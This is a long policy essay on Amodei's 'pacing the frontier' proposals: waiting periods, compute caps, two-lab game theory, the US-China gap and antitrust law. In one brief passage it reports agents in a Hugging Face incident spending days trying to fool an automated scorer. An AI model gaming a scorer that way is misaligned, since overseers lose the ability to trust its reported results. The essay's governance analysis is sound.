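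Amodei next called for frontier companies in democratic countries to set common safety standards and limits on "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Sacks said the labs could simply agree on these shared limits among themselves.

Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, to the extent they could verify it. In November, Amodei described this as seeking coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", and praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. He did not insist that the steps happen in order.

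Amodei hoped his plan would gain a year or two, but he put the American lead over China at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases (Parekh 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*). A two-year American slowdown would use up that lead unless China slowed down too. Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a much longer slowdown, made a similar objection. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years and would therefore probably require an international agreement (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

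Pacing in America might also slow China somewhat, though nobody knows by how much. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *How to pace the US frontier* that Chinese companies learn from American models and could steal American methods, so they would have less to copy if American labs slowed down.

### The five principles of November

In the sequel, Amodei turned the plan into an outline for a federal law, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. It has five parts:

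- **Risk assessment.** A company would assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models. Government could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk to the public.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them, as Anthropic had done by choice.
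- **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A lab would have to wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.
- **Pacing.** Once models reached certain levels of capability, a lab could not train or deploy them without matching improvements in safety and security.

Amodei also changed his position on state laws. In 2025 he had preferred a uniform national standard, and the draft bill that leaked from Anthropic in October 2026 would have overridden many state laws. Six weeks later he wrote that a federal law should be "primarily" a floor and that states should be free to go further in most areas (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). He thus gave up on broadly overriding state laws, which was the main thing Sacks wanted from a federal law.

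In June, Amodei wrote about stopping a model's deployment or reversing its release. By November, he wanted government to be able to stop training and internal use too. The Hugging Face incident helps explain the change. The main model in the attack was one that OpenAI had not released, so a regulator who could act only at release would have been too late.

Amodei wanted a "well-defined administrative process" for these decisions, to prevent arbitrary or secret judgements. He suggested that Congress could let the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence decide when to require a pause, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Lifland supported the power to require pauses because he trusted companies even less to judge their own risks, but he expected disputes over it because nobody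 can yet reliably assess how dangerous a model is.

### The 60- to 90-day wait

Amodei's most specific proposal was the speed limit, a wait of "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" before a lab could use a new model for research on its successor. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. If a lab finished training a much better model on 1 March, a 90-day wait would require its researchers to rely on older models for that research until 30 May. The proposal would not by itself stop the lab from selling the new model in the meantime.

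Anthropic adopted a 14-day version of this as an experiment. Parekh noted that its staff can still use the new model for safety and security work during those two weeks, so safety researchers get the best model before capability researchers do. This head start is sensible because it directly addresses the worry that safety work is falling behind. But 14 days is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei recommended for everyone.

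The Axios report *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) described the 14-day wait but not the 60-to-90-day wait or the power to block models. A Reuters story carried by The Straits Times gave both waiting times and attributed the difference to commercial pressure.

Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, on its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Separately, it paused the release of new frontier models while it improved the software that detects misuse. CyberScoop conflated the two delays, though a company can delay training a future model while selling its current one. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the training delay, and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

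Lifland used his group's model of AI progress to estimate how long these measures would delay two milestones: an AI system as good at AI research as the best human researchers, and one able to do nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to top-level AI research | Delay to nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days for every improved model | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
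| Wait of 14 days for every improved model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Lifland estimated that the six-week delay to pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thought the model slightly understated the effect. Research continues during the delay, so the lab can recover most of the lost time. Amodei and Lifland could both be right, since six weeks may set Anthropic back considerably against its rivals while hardly changing when dangerous AI arrives.

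The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström was harsher. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposed that Anthropic might build six more generations of Claude before losing the ability to stop them, and calculated that six waits of 14 days would gain 84 days. The same calculation with waits of 60 to 90 days gives 360 to 540 days, close to the year or two Amodei wanted. But these totals hold only if no progress happens during each wait. In practice, people and older models would continue the research, which is presumably why Lifland's estimates are so much lower.

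Lifland's estimates are very uncertain and come from a group that favours stronger measures. If they are roughly right, even the longer wait would provide only a fraction of the time that Amodei thought necessary in September. The rest would have to come from a much longer wait, the fifth principle, or an agreement between countries.

### Who would have to act

Anthropic can carry out some of the programme by itself, while other parts mean nothing unless rivals or governments join in.

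| Element | Anthropic alone | Other firms | Law or government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment before training and internal use | Possible; it already publishes risk reports | Not needed to begin | Needed to bind every lab; SB 53 covers part of it |
| Outside testing and audits | Agreed in October to an assessment by METR | Not needed to begin | Needed to make tests compulsory |
| Power to block training or release | Can only restrain itself | Can only restrain themselves | Essential |
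| Embedded evaluators | Adopted, with METR, SecureBio and Accenture | Not needed to begin | Needed to make unwilling rivals admit them |
| Wait before a new model helps build the next | Adopted for 14 days, as an experiment | Needed for a common limit | Proposed for 60 to 90 days |
| Safety conditions at set capability levels | Has delayed training and releases by its own judgement | Needed for common levels | Needed to enforce them |
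| Coordination among democracies | Cannot do alone | Essential | Needed for some kinds of agreement |
| Global coordination | Cannot do alone | Helpful | Essential |

Amodei's case for law is therefore stronger for the power to block than for the 90-day wait. Anthropic could adopt the wait now without a law, and Häggström thought it should, whatever its rivals did. Amodei wants a law because a lab that waits alone may fall behind, but whether it would depends on how rivals behave. A company cannot, however, give an outside authority lasting power over itself.

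### How anyone would measure the speed

Less than two weeks before the sequel, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one knew what pacing meant or how to do it. Amodei's 90-day waiting period was a partial answer. Its length is easy to measure, but deciding which models it should apply to is much harder.

Amodei's wording covers a model with "significantly greater capabilities". If a law defined this as a 10% improvement on some agreed scale, a lab could produce five models in succession, each 9% better than the last, and end up with one 54% better without having to wait. Legislators could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that had completed a wait, but they would still need an agreed scale.

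No existing scale for measuring model capability is obviously good enough. Labs compare models by their scores on standard tests, but a test stops measuring improvement once models get nearly everything right. Labs can also train models to do well or badly on particular tests. The Hugging Face agents spent days trying to fool an automated scorer, and a law that depended on scores could face the same problem.

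Parekh reported that Amodei gave OpenAI credit for proposing a yardstick based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). Perplexity gives a smoother scale than a test with a maximum score. But further training can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it much better at predicting text, so a single number for general ability could miss the abilities that matter most.

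A simpler rule would make labs wait three months before using any new model in their research, however small the improvement. Lifland assumed this in his estimates and called the assumption generous. The rule would remove the argument about what counts as "significant", but it would also delay the use of a model that had only a minor fault corrected. Labs would press for exceptions, and legislators would again have to decide which changes were large enough to matter.

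The law would also have to define which work was prohibited during the wait. Amodei noted that labs have used AI for years on mundane jobs such as writing code to filter data, and a better filter makes the next model better. Safety research can also improve models, since making a model follow instructions more reliably makes it more useful. Some work would be hard to classify even for an honest lab, and a lab could deliberately label capability research as safety work.

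Someone would then have to check that labs were complying. Lifland (2026) pointed out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a lab could evade nearly any such limit by doing the forbidden research on unmonitored chips. He concluded that even a waiting period needs audited records of how a company uses its computing power. Embedded evaluators could help, but only if they could see how all of that computing power was used.

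In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, his colleagues Dean and Larsen (2026) describe what the records might look like. Companies would log every job, with details such as who ran it, on which model and with what data, so that auditors could separate capability research from everything else. Dean and Larsen think a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic method, but that further checks could keep the error to about 6%. That figure is an estimate, as nobody has yet tried the system at a frontier lab.

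They prefer to slow development by capping the computing power a lab may use for capability research. In their example, capability research falls from 64% to about 20% of a lab's computing power, while serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. Larsen and Dean estimated that a cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay an AI-driven explosion in capabilities by about a year. Auditors would count chips and hours instead of having to measure capability. But researchers also find ways to do more with the same chips, so the pace of progress under a cap would still be uncertain.

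Amodei was open to a cap but preferred his fifth principle because, CyberScoop reported, it gives labs an incentive to build safer technology. Under that principle, a lab that made its models safe quickly could go faster, whereas a cap would slow careful and careless labs equally. However, the principle requires regulators to measure safety as well as capability.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argued that nobody knows, even in theory, how to show convincingly that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to make disputed judgements under heavy pressure to let development continue, and might end up approving dangerous models. Westover works with Lifland and his colleagues and shares their preference for a cap, but the objection is serious for Amodei, who himself wants more time because researchers don't yet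 understand these systems well enough.

The waiting period is easier to defend than the fifth principle because a regulator can apply it without deciding whether a model is safe. If it covered every new model a lab used in its research, with a short list of exceptions, the regulator would need dates and reliable records of computing power, but no exact measure of capability. This rule would be cruder than the one Amodei proposed, and by Lifland's estimates, a wait of 60 to 90 days would be fairly weak.

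## Whether a lab can slow down without a rule that binds its rivals

A waiting period, a cap on computing power and the authority to block models all need somebody to enforce them. In his September reply to Amodei, Sacks argued that the labs could hold back without an enforcer, because Anthropic and OpenAI were themselves the frontier and could simply agree not to build superintelligence.

Sacks refused to give the labs anything in return. As Constantin reported, he told them to stop pretending that the government had to suspend antitrust law first, and to stop demanding an approval process that would supersede product liability. He also questioned the independence of METR, the evaluation group Amodei had suggested placing inside the labs. Two days later, in an interview with CBS News, he said again that safety was up to the developers.

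Others had made the argument before his post. When lab employees published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) in July, the most common complaint, according to The AI Daily Brief, was that they were asking the government for something they could do themselves. The software executive Steven Sinofsky mocked them: "Please government, stop the very work I am doing". People who fear AI far more than Sacks does have made a similar demand. In November, Ralston (2026) appealed to developers rather than Congress in *Stop!*, begging everyone building frontier AI to stop before a model took control.

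The petition, which 1,386 employees have now signed, had already justified involving the government on the grounds that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Sinofsky's joke was also a little unfair, because an engineer can resign but can't slow a company down. Sacks directed the argument at chief executives, who have the power to do that.

Sacks was right that nobody should have to pay a company to stop doing something it considers reckless. But a legal exemption isn't a payment if the labs can't lawfully agree without one. His advice also seemed to conflict with what he had said three weeks earlier. According to Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026), he warned on his podcast that a self-regulatory body for AI would start out voluntary, become mandatory and put open models at a disadvantage. He could reply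 that a promise not to build something burdens only the company making it. But labs that made such promises to each other would want someone to check them, and the checker might closely resemble the body he had warned about.

### A game with two labs

Whether the labs would keep an agreement depends on what each could gain by breaking it. Suppose two equally capable labs each decide whether to slow down or race, without knowing what the other will do. The scores below are invented, and higher is better. The two versions of the game differ only in what happens to a lab that races alone.

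| What the labs do | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 3 each | 3 each |
| One races, one slows down | Racer 4, slower lab 0 | Racer 2, slower lab 0 |
| Both race | 1 each | 1 each |

In a prisoner's dilemma between two labs, a lab that races alone wins the market. If its rival slows down, a lab gets 4 points by racing and 3 by slowing down. If its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing down. Racing is better by one point either way, so both labs race and get 1 each, though each would get 3 if both slowed down. Exchanging promises to slow down doesn't help, because each lab still gains by breaking its own.

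A penalty for racing changes this if it is worth more than one point. With a penalty of 2, a lab whose rival slows down gets 2 by racing and 3 by slowing. If its rival races, it gets −1 by racing and 0 by slowing. Both labs slow down, and neither incurs the penalty. A lab could therefore sincerely ask for a law against what it is doing.

In the assurance game, the lone racer gets only 2, because racing makes a serious accident more likely and the accident would hurt the racer too. If its rival slows down, a lab now does better by slowing down too, getting 3 instead of 2. If its rival races, the lab still does better by racing. Both labs will keep slowing down if each trusts the other to do the same, and both will keep racing if neither trusts the other.

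The scores also determine how much trust the labs need. If a lab thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p*, slowing is worth 3*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1, so slowing is better when *p* is above one half. Embedded evaluators could raise *p* without a law by letting each lab know what the other was doing. But they would raise it very little if rivals thought the evaluators were biased, so Sacks's doubts about METR, if justified, are a problem for his own proposal as well as Amodei's.

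Sacks's case is stronger because real labs choose more than once. If the prisoner's dilemma is repeated, two labs can agree to slow down, with each racing for good once the other races. When there is a 50% chance of another round after each one, a lab that keeps the agreement can expect two rounds at 3 points, or 6 in total. A lab that breaks it gets 4 points at once and can expect one more round at 1 point, for a total of 5, so the agreement holds without any law. If the chance of another round is only 20%, keeping the agreement is worth 3.75 points and breaking it is worth 4.25, so the agreement collapses. The two choices are worth the same when the chance is one in three.

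The two men's older disagreement about self-improvement matters most here. Sacks argued in August 2025 that no lab would pull far ahead and that the leaders would keep overtaking one another. If so, there will be many more rounds of competition, and rivals will later punish a lab that cheats. Amodei thinks AI is already speeding up its own development. A lab that expected its next model to give it an unbeatable lead would have little reason to keep a promise, because it would see little chance of another round. Punishment also requires the other labs to notice the cheating, which is hard when a lab can use a powerful model internally for months without announcing it.

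### Which game the labs are playing

Sacks doesn't think racing is especially dangerous. In June 2026 he compared alarm about AI to alarm about climate change and said there was "very little evidence" of an imminent catastrophe, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. He added that he was open to evidence, and said Anthropic's Mythos was "at the level of a cyber weapon". If he is right about catastrophe, a lab that races alone keeps its 4 points, and an agreement to slow down needs repeated rounds or a penalty to hold. He would probably also say that slowing down together is worth less than 3 points, because it delays useful products to prevent an unlikely disaster.

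His reply therefore makes most sense as a challenge based on the labs' own assumptions. If they believe racing could cause an accident that ruins them, they are in the assurance game and only have to trust each other to slow down.

Amodei's warnings partly fit that description, but he has also described a commercial race to the bottom, which is closer to the prisoner's dilemma. He wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This implies that a lab slowing down without coordination would lose some of that advantage.

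A chief executive might honestly think that racing is terrible for the world and still find that it benefits the lab, because most of the harm from an accident would fall on other people. Suppose that racing alone carries an expected harm to society of 20 points, and that the lab bears 5% of it. The lab's score for racing alone then drops by one point, from 4 to 3, which is the same as it would get by slowing down. If the lab bore 10% of the harm, its score would fall to 2.

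Sacks could fairly answer that nobody forces Amodei to maximise profit. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors can weigh a public purpose against shareholders' returns. That answer is more useful to a company deciding whether to slow down than to one predicting whether its rivals will.

The labs may also disagree about the danger. If one lab is worried and would get 2 by racing alone, while the other is unworried and would get 4, the unworried lab races whatever the other does. The worried lab knows this, so it races too, however sincere its worry, because it would get 1 for racing and 0 for slowing.

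The more labs there are, the harder it is for each to trust that all the others will slow down. Suppose there are five, and slowing down benefits a lab only if the other four do it too. If each of those four is 80% likely to slow down, independently, the chance that all of them will is 0.8⁴, or 41%. That is below the 50% that the assurance game requires. Each would have to be about 84% likely to slow down to reach it.

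### What the other leaders said

Sam Altman agreed with Amodei the same day, saying that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks and would also give independent evaluators employee-like access (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Elon Musk, who had signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, wrote only "Dario is right" (Grech, 2026, *Dario Is Right*). Grech noted that by 17 September neither man had defended the idea against the president's attacks.

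OpenAI has come close to accepting Sacks's challenge. In a policy statement, it promised to work with other frontier labs on a voluntary standards effort "with or without government support". In the same statement, it backed four bills in California and called for international work on when development should slow or stop. OpenAI seems to think companies can begin without the government but can't do everything without it.

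Semafor reported that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, disagreed in July with the employees' call for pacing, writing in *The Wall Street Journal* that superintelligence shouldn't be "restricted to a few institutions". He was surprised that the discussion was "so filled with doom". His view resembles Sacks's, and he is the closest match in the industry to the unworried lab in the example. Meta did sign the White House accord in September, so he was willing to make some promises alongside his competitors, but it is unclear whether he would promise to slow down.

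Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips most labs train on, had criticized Amodei for longer, telling reporters in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said. Nvidia also signed the accord, although slower AI development would presumably reduce demand for its chips.

Vice President JD Vance remarked that the AI companies were begging for regulation. A company stuck in a prisoner's dilemma would do that, since a rule that binds everyone raises its score from 1 to 3, but so might a company that wanted protection from cheaper competitors. Vance's remark is a reason to look closely at what the companies are asking for, but it doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

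Trump rejected calls for a slowdown. At his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, he told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins, and called the people asking for a slowdown a negative force (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). On 14 September, according to Grech, he dismissed the idea as a "sick conspiracy" and said that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

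Sacks told the labs they were free to slow down, but the president he advises treated slowing down as a way to lose to China. A lab that took Sacks's advice would have had reason to worry about the White House's reaction, particularly Anthropic, which was already in court with the administration. Trump softened somewhat within weeks. On 29 September the companies signed his voluntary accord, which Amodei credits with advocating steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. Trump was evidently willing to have the labs coordinate on safety, at least when this wasn't described as slowing down.

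### How close the outsiders are

Even a perfect agreement among the American labs would leave out Chinese developers such as Moonshot, which releases the weights of its Kimi models for anyone to download and run. If these developers are close behind, they can overtake American labs that slow down.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap between open and closed models in days. For each open model, he counted the days between the first time a publicly available closed model reached the same score on an index combining many tests and the release of the open model's weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had been 95 days behind, but Meta's Llama 3.1 was only 71 days behind in 2024, so the gap has not shrunk steadily. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months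 behind* reported another estimate in September, from Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser.

| Who is behind | Estimated gap | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 4 November 2026 | 64 days | Raschka |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, on 3 December 2026 | 177 days | Raschka |
| Chinese open models, September 2026 | About 4 months | Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware |
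| China in general, late 2026 | At most 6 to 12 months in most cases | Amodei |

Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is close to the smaller figures for the American labs' lead. If each day of waiting reduced that lead by a day, a 90-day wait would leave them three days ahead starting from the December gap, but 26 days behind starting from the November gap.

That calculation is too pessimistic because research continues during a wait. Lifland accounts for this and estimates that a three-month lead would last until AI matched the best human researchers, but would be gone before AI could do nearly all white-collar work, if Chinese developers kept up their pace.

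A lab that waited alone would have much less time before it fell behind. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), on the model Moonshot began selling access to on 23 October, compared Kimi's score with those of its American competitors on another index from the same testing company. Kimi scored 55, behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Anthropic's Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53. With three American labs tied at that score, one that held back for 60 days would fall behind its American rivals well before it fell behind China.

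### What the gaps leave out

Small choices in measurement change these figures a lot. Kimi's gap grew by 29 days in the 29 days after its weights came out because no better open model appeared. Moonshot had been selling access to the model for 12 days before releasing the weights, so the company itself was 52 days behind rather than 64. On the index Willison used, the only model ahead of Kimi was about a month old, which makes the gap even shorter.

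Raschka warns that labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models. This matters for pacing because Amodei's waiting period would restrict how labs use new models internally, possibly long before they sell them. If American labs hold back their best models longer than Moonshot does, their real lead is larger than the public one.

A test score is also a poor guide to what a model is good for. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue against measuring models from different years with a single set of tests, because "every benchmark is a product of a particular era". They thought that nobody had done economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that caused a stir in January 2025, whereas Kimi K3 could do many of the programming tasks that earn Anthropic its money. On Raschka's measure, R1 was 130 days behind and K3 was 95,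 a difference that hardly conveys how much more K3 threatened American companies.

The scores don't measure computing power either. Anthropic argues that democracies have a substantial lead in it, thanks largely to American companies and their allies. A Chinese lab with an equally good model but fewer chips could run fewer copies of it on research, and so would gain less from recursive self-improvement. By this reasoning, China could be three months behind on tests but further behind in the race that worries Amodei.

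Chinese progress also depends partly on American progress. *America First*, drawing on a rough estimate by the researcher Gavin Leech, suggests that pacing American labs would probably slow open models elsewhere too, so the United States might keep its lead. This is speculation, as the author acknowledges, but it is consistent with Lifland's argument that Chinese companies would have less to copy.

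Amodei thinks the American lead over China is big enough to allow reasonable precautions, and that the United States has other ways to hold China back. According to Mowshowitz, who agrees with him, Amodei asked Congress to pass three bills for this purpose, including ones known as AI Overwatch and Chip Security. This part of his plan requires the government, because an agreement among labs can't control what other companies export.

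Competition with China is a bigger problem for Sacks's position than for Amodei's, because a 90-day delay reduces America's lead by the same amount whether it is required by law or voluntary. If the lead was too small in July to let a regulator reduce it, as Sacks argued in the post that Axios reported, it was too small in September to let the labs reduce it voluntarily. He can answer this only by saying that he never expected the labs to delay, or that a voluntary delay is easier to abandon when China catches up. The second answer is reasonable, but it also explains why rivals would hesitate to rely on a lab's promise to delay.

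### The case for going first

A lab might still do some good by slowing down alone, because the leader affects how fast everyone else moves. Amodei concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field". If Anthropic held back its best work, its competitors would have less to imitate and less reason to hurry. He says leading also makes the Race to the Top work better, but admits in a footnote that it works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. Mowshowitz used this admission to argue that Anthropic could set a good example from second or joint first place without pushing the frontier.

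Good practices sometimes spread without a law. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. He says that after a few such conversations, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. Only he and the recruits can confirm this, but there is a public example from September. Within hours of Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators, Altman made the same promise for OpenAI, its biggest rival, with no waiver, payment or threat of a fine. Admitting evaluators is much easier than slowing research, though, so the example shows only that labs will copy each other's easier promises.

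A lab that commits first can limit its disadvantage by promising to slow down only if its rivals do too. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett proposed a scheme in which frontier developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause together when a model fails. In the assurance game, a lab that publicly commits to such a scheme gives its rivals a reason to expect restraint, and it doesn't have to slow down alone if they refuse. Anthropic's June offer to pause if other leading labs did so on the same terms was similar, except that it depended on labs in several countries joining. An offer limited to the American labs would have been much easier for Altman and Musk to accept in September.

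Anthropic can also afford some lost sales. Karpf noted that it had been profitable for two quarters in a row, and its cash reserves are large enough to keep it operating through a delay of several months. There is also a moral argument that doesn't depend on rivals. Ralston wrote that humanity's future was not the developers' to gamble with, and a company that accepts this shouldn't take the gamble just because someone else otherwise will. Amodei accepts a version of this principle. He wrote in November that "we would stop" if Anthropic ever came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, but he doesn't think the danger is that great yet.

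### The case that going first fails

If one lab slows down alone, its rivals keep advancing the frontier. Sacks made a similar point about bankruptcy in November 2025, when he ruled out a federal bailout for AI companies. "If one fails, others will take its place", he wrote, according to Stocktwits' *No Federal Bailout for AI, Says David Sacks*. The same would be true of a lab that slowed down out of caution. Its customers and some of its staff would move to competitors, and the least cautious companies would set the pace.

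Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay slowed the industry by two or three days. Even if that estimate is too low by a factor of five, the industry slowed by only about two weeks. The delay may still have given Anthropic time it needed to make its own model safer, but it was a very inefficient way to slow the industry down.

The labs' behaviour after September also suggests that agreeing with Amodei was easier than acting on that agreement. In *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, rahulxyz (2026) pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had released stronger models within about two weeks of Amodei's essay, and concluded that people should ignore what labs say about risk. The releases are fairly weak evidence for that conclusion. Amodei had written that progress would continue, and models released so soon after his essay were probably almost finished when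 he wrote it.

A lab that calls for a slowdown but keeps racing may still be sincere. In a prisoner's dilemma, labs that want to slow down behave just like labs that don't, because each of them races until something changes the payoffs. Whether a lab slows down alone therefore reveals little about its sincerity. A better test is whether it supports a specific rule that would bind it along with everyone else. By that test, Anthropic's record in the autumn of 2026 is mixed. Its leaked draft bill disappointed many people who wanted strong regulation, but six weeks later Amodei endorsed a longer waiting period for every lab than the one Anthropic had adopted for itself.

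## Whether an agreement to slow down would break antitrust law

On 12 September 2026, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI that they could simply agree not to build superintelligence. Six days later, four customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that they had agreed to slow down.

### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits any "contract, combination … or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". The government and customers can both enforce it, and customers who win receive three times their losses.

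An agreement doesn't have to be written or spoken, because courts can infer one from how companies behave. But there must be one. A company may decide by itself to make less, charge more or stop a line of research, and its competitors may notice and do the same. Anthropic was free to delay pretraining by six weeks, and OpenAI could choose a similar delay for its own reasons. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that to get a case past its first stage, plaintiffs must state facts that suggest an agreement, and that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough.

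A joint promise is different because it removes the fear of losing customers. If OpenAI slows down alone, its subscribers may switch to Claude, and that risk pushes it to keep improving ChatGPT. If Anthropic promises to slow down too, OpenAI no longer faces that pressure, and subscribers have no better product to switch to. This is why courts are suspicious of agreements between competitors to limit what they produce.

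The same reasoning applies to limits on new technology. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four big American carmakers and their trade association for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. The carmakers had presented the arrangement as cooperation against smog. They settled the case without admitting wrongdoing.

The law is therefore most awkward for labs that try to solve the problem of trust. A lab can reduce the danger of going first by promising to slow down only if its rivals do, but that promise looks like an offer, and a rival's public reply can look like acceptance. Even an offer nobody accepts can lead to a case under a separate law that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces. In 2006 the FTC settled with Valassis, a printer of newspaper coupons, after its chief executive used a public call with investors to propose ending a price war with its only rival.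 The FTC didn't claim that the rival had accepted.

Some agreements are illegal *per se*, meaning a court doesn't ask whether they did harm in the particular case. These include price-fixing, the usual example, and plain agreements to limit output. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harmed competition. The companies can then show that it also helped competition, for instance by making a better product possible. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

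If five labs agreed on a common test for whether a model can help make a biological weapon, a court would almost certainly apply the rule of reason and would probably allow it. If they agreed not to train more capable models before 2028, customers would call the agreement a limit on output and ask the court to condemn it automatically. The court might hesitate, because judges reserve automatic condemnation for arrangements they know well, and they have no experience with agreements to slow AI.

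Even under the rule of reason, the labs would struggle to use their main argument. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Amodei's argument for pacing is similar, since he thinks commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. The labs would do better to argue that customers want safe models and that common standards help companies supply them, though this is a good defence of testing and a weaker defence of limiting progress.

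### The waiver and the cartel accusation

In his September essay, Amodei called some forms of coordination on pace "legally challenging". He thought it would help if the government mediated between the labs "or at least" enabled their discussions, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). He wrote that the government wouldn't have to take part but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations."

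Sacks replied that the labs should stop pretending the government had to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", as Constantin reported. A cartel is a group of competitors that agree to limit competition, usually to keep prices high. Altman wrote that OpenAI welcomed federal safety requirements but didn't need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work.

Following Sacks's advice literally would be risky. An agreement between Anthropic and OpenAI not to build a certain kind of model would be an agreement between competitors about what to produce, which Section 1 covers. Sacks's encouragement wouldn't protect them, either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies accused of propping up gasoline prices argued that federal officials had known about and approved their scheme. The Supreme Court held that informal approval by officials gave the companies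 no immunity. Sacks, as co-chair of an advisory council, had no power to grant immunity.

One way to make his position consistent is to suppose that he may have used "agree" loosely, to mean that each chief executive should decide independently not to build superintelligence. This would be lawful, but it wouldn't give either company the assurance about its rival that Amodei wanted from coordination.

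More likely, Sacks thinks an honest safety agreement is already legal, so a company that asks for an exemption must want to do something worse. Many antitrust specialists would agree that such an agreement is legal. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked experts with a wide range of political views whether labs would need special protection to coordinate a slower rollout of new capabilities. Nearly all opposed a congressional exemption. One pointed to a "long history" of industries using safety as an excuse for standards that reduced competition.

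The second half doesn't follow. A company may ask for an exemption because it doesn't know what a court will decide, and the experts disagreed about that. Some thought the rule of reason could deal with genuine safety cooperation. Another cited the *Professional Engineers* decision and doubted that courts could weigh safety against lost competition at all. Most wanted the Justice Department or the FTC to give the labs guidance. Sacks could have recommended this without conceding any of his argument, because guidance can limit the labs as well as reassure them.

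Amodei's request also has a weakness, because labs most need legal protection to agree on how fast each of them will go, and a waiver that covered this would not be very narrow. They can already discuss how to test a model or contain a runaway agent at fairly low legal risk, provided they avoid prices and release plans. By October, AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a "broad exemption" that would let them slow down together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In the administration's phrase, a "moat" is an investor's term for whatever protects a business from competitors.

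Critics of the administration were also suspicious of the request. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called it "a ruse", though they proposed a way to structure safety talks among the companies until Washington had better leadership. Suspicion is reasonable when the exemption is broad, because companies that may discuss the pace of research in private can easily start discussing prices. There is less reason for it if officials can attend the meetings and read the agreement.

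### *Buist v. Anthropic*

The four customers filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in a federal court in northern California on 18 September. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* described them as AI users from Florida and California. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They are asking for triple damages and an order to end the alleged agreement.

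The plaintiffs object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026). They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to the companies lobbying for regulation or asking for an exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements among profit-seeking companies controlled its safety.

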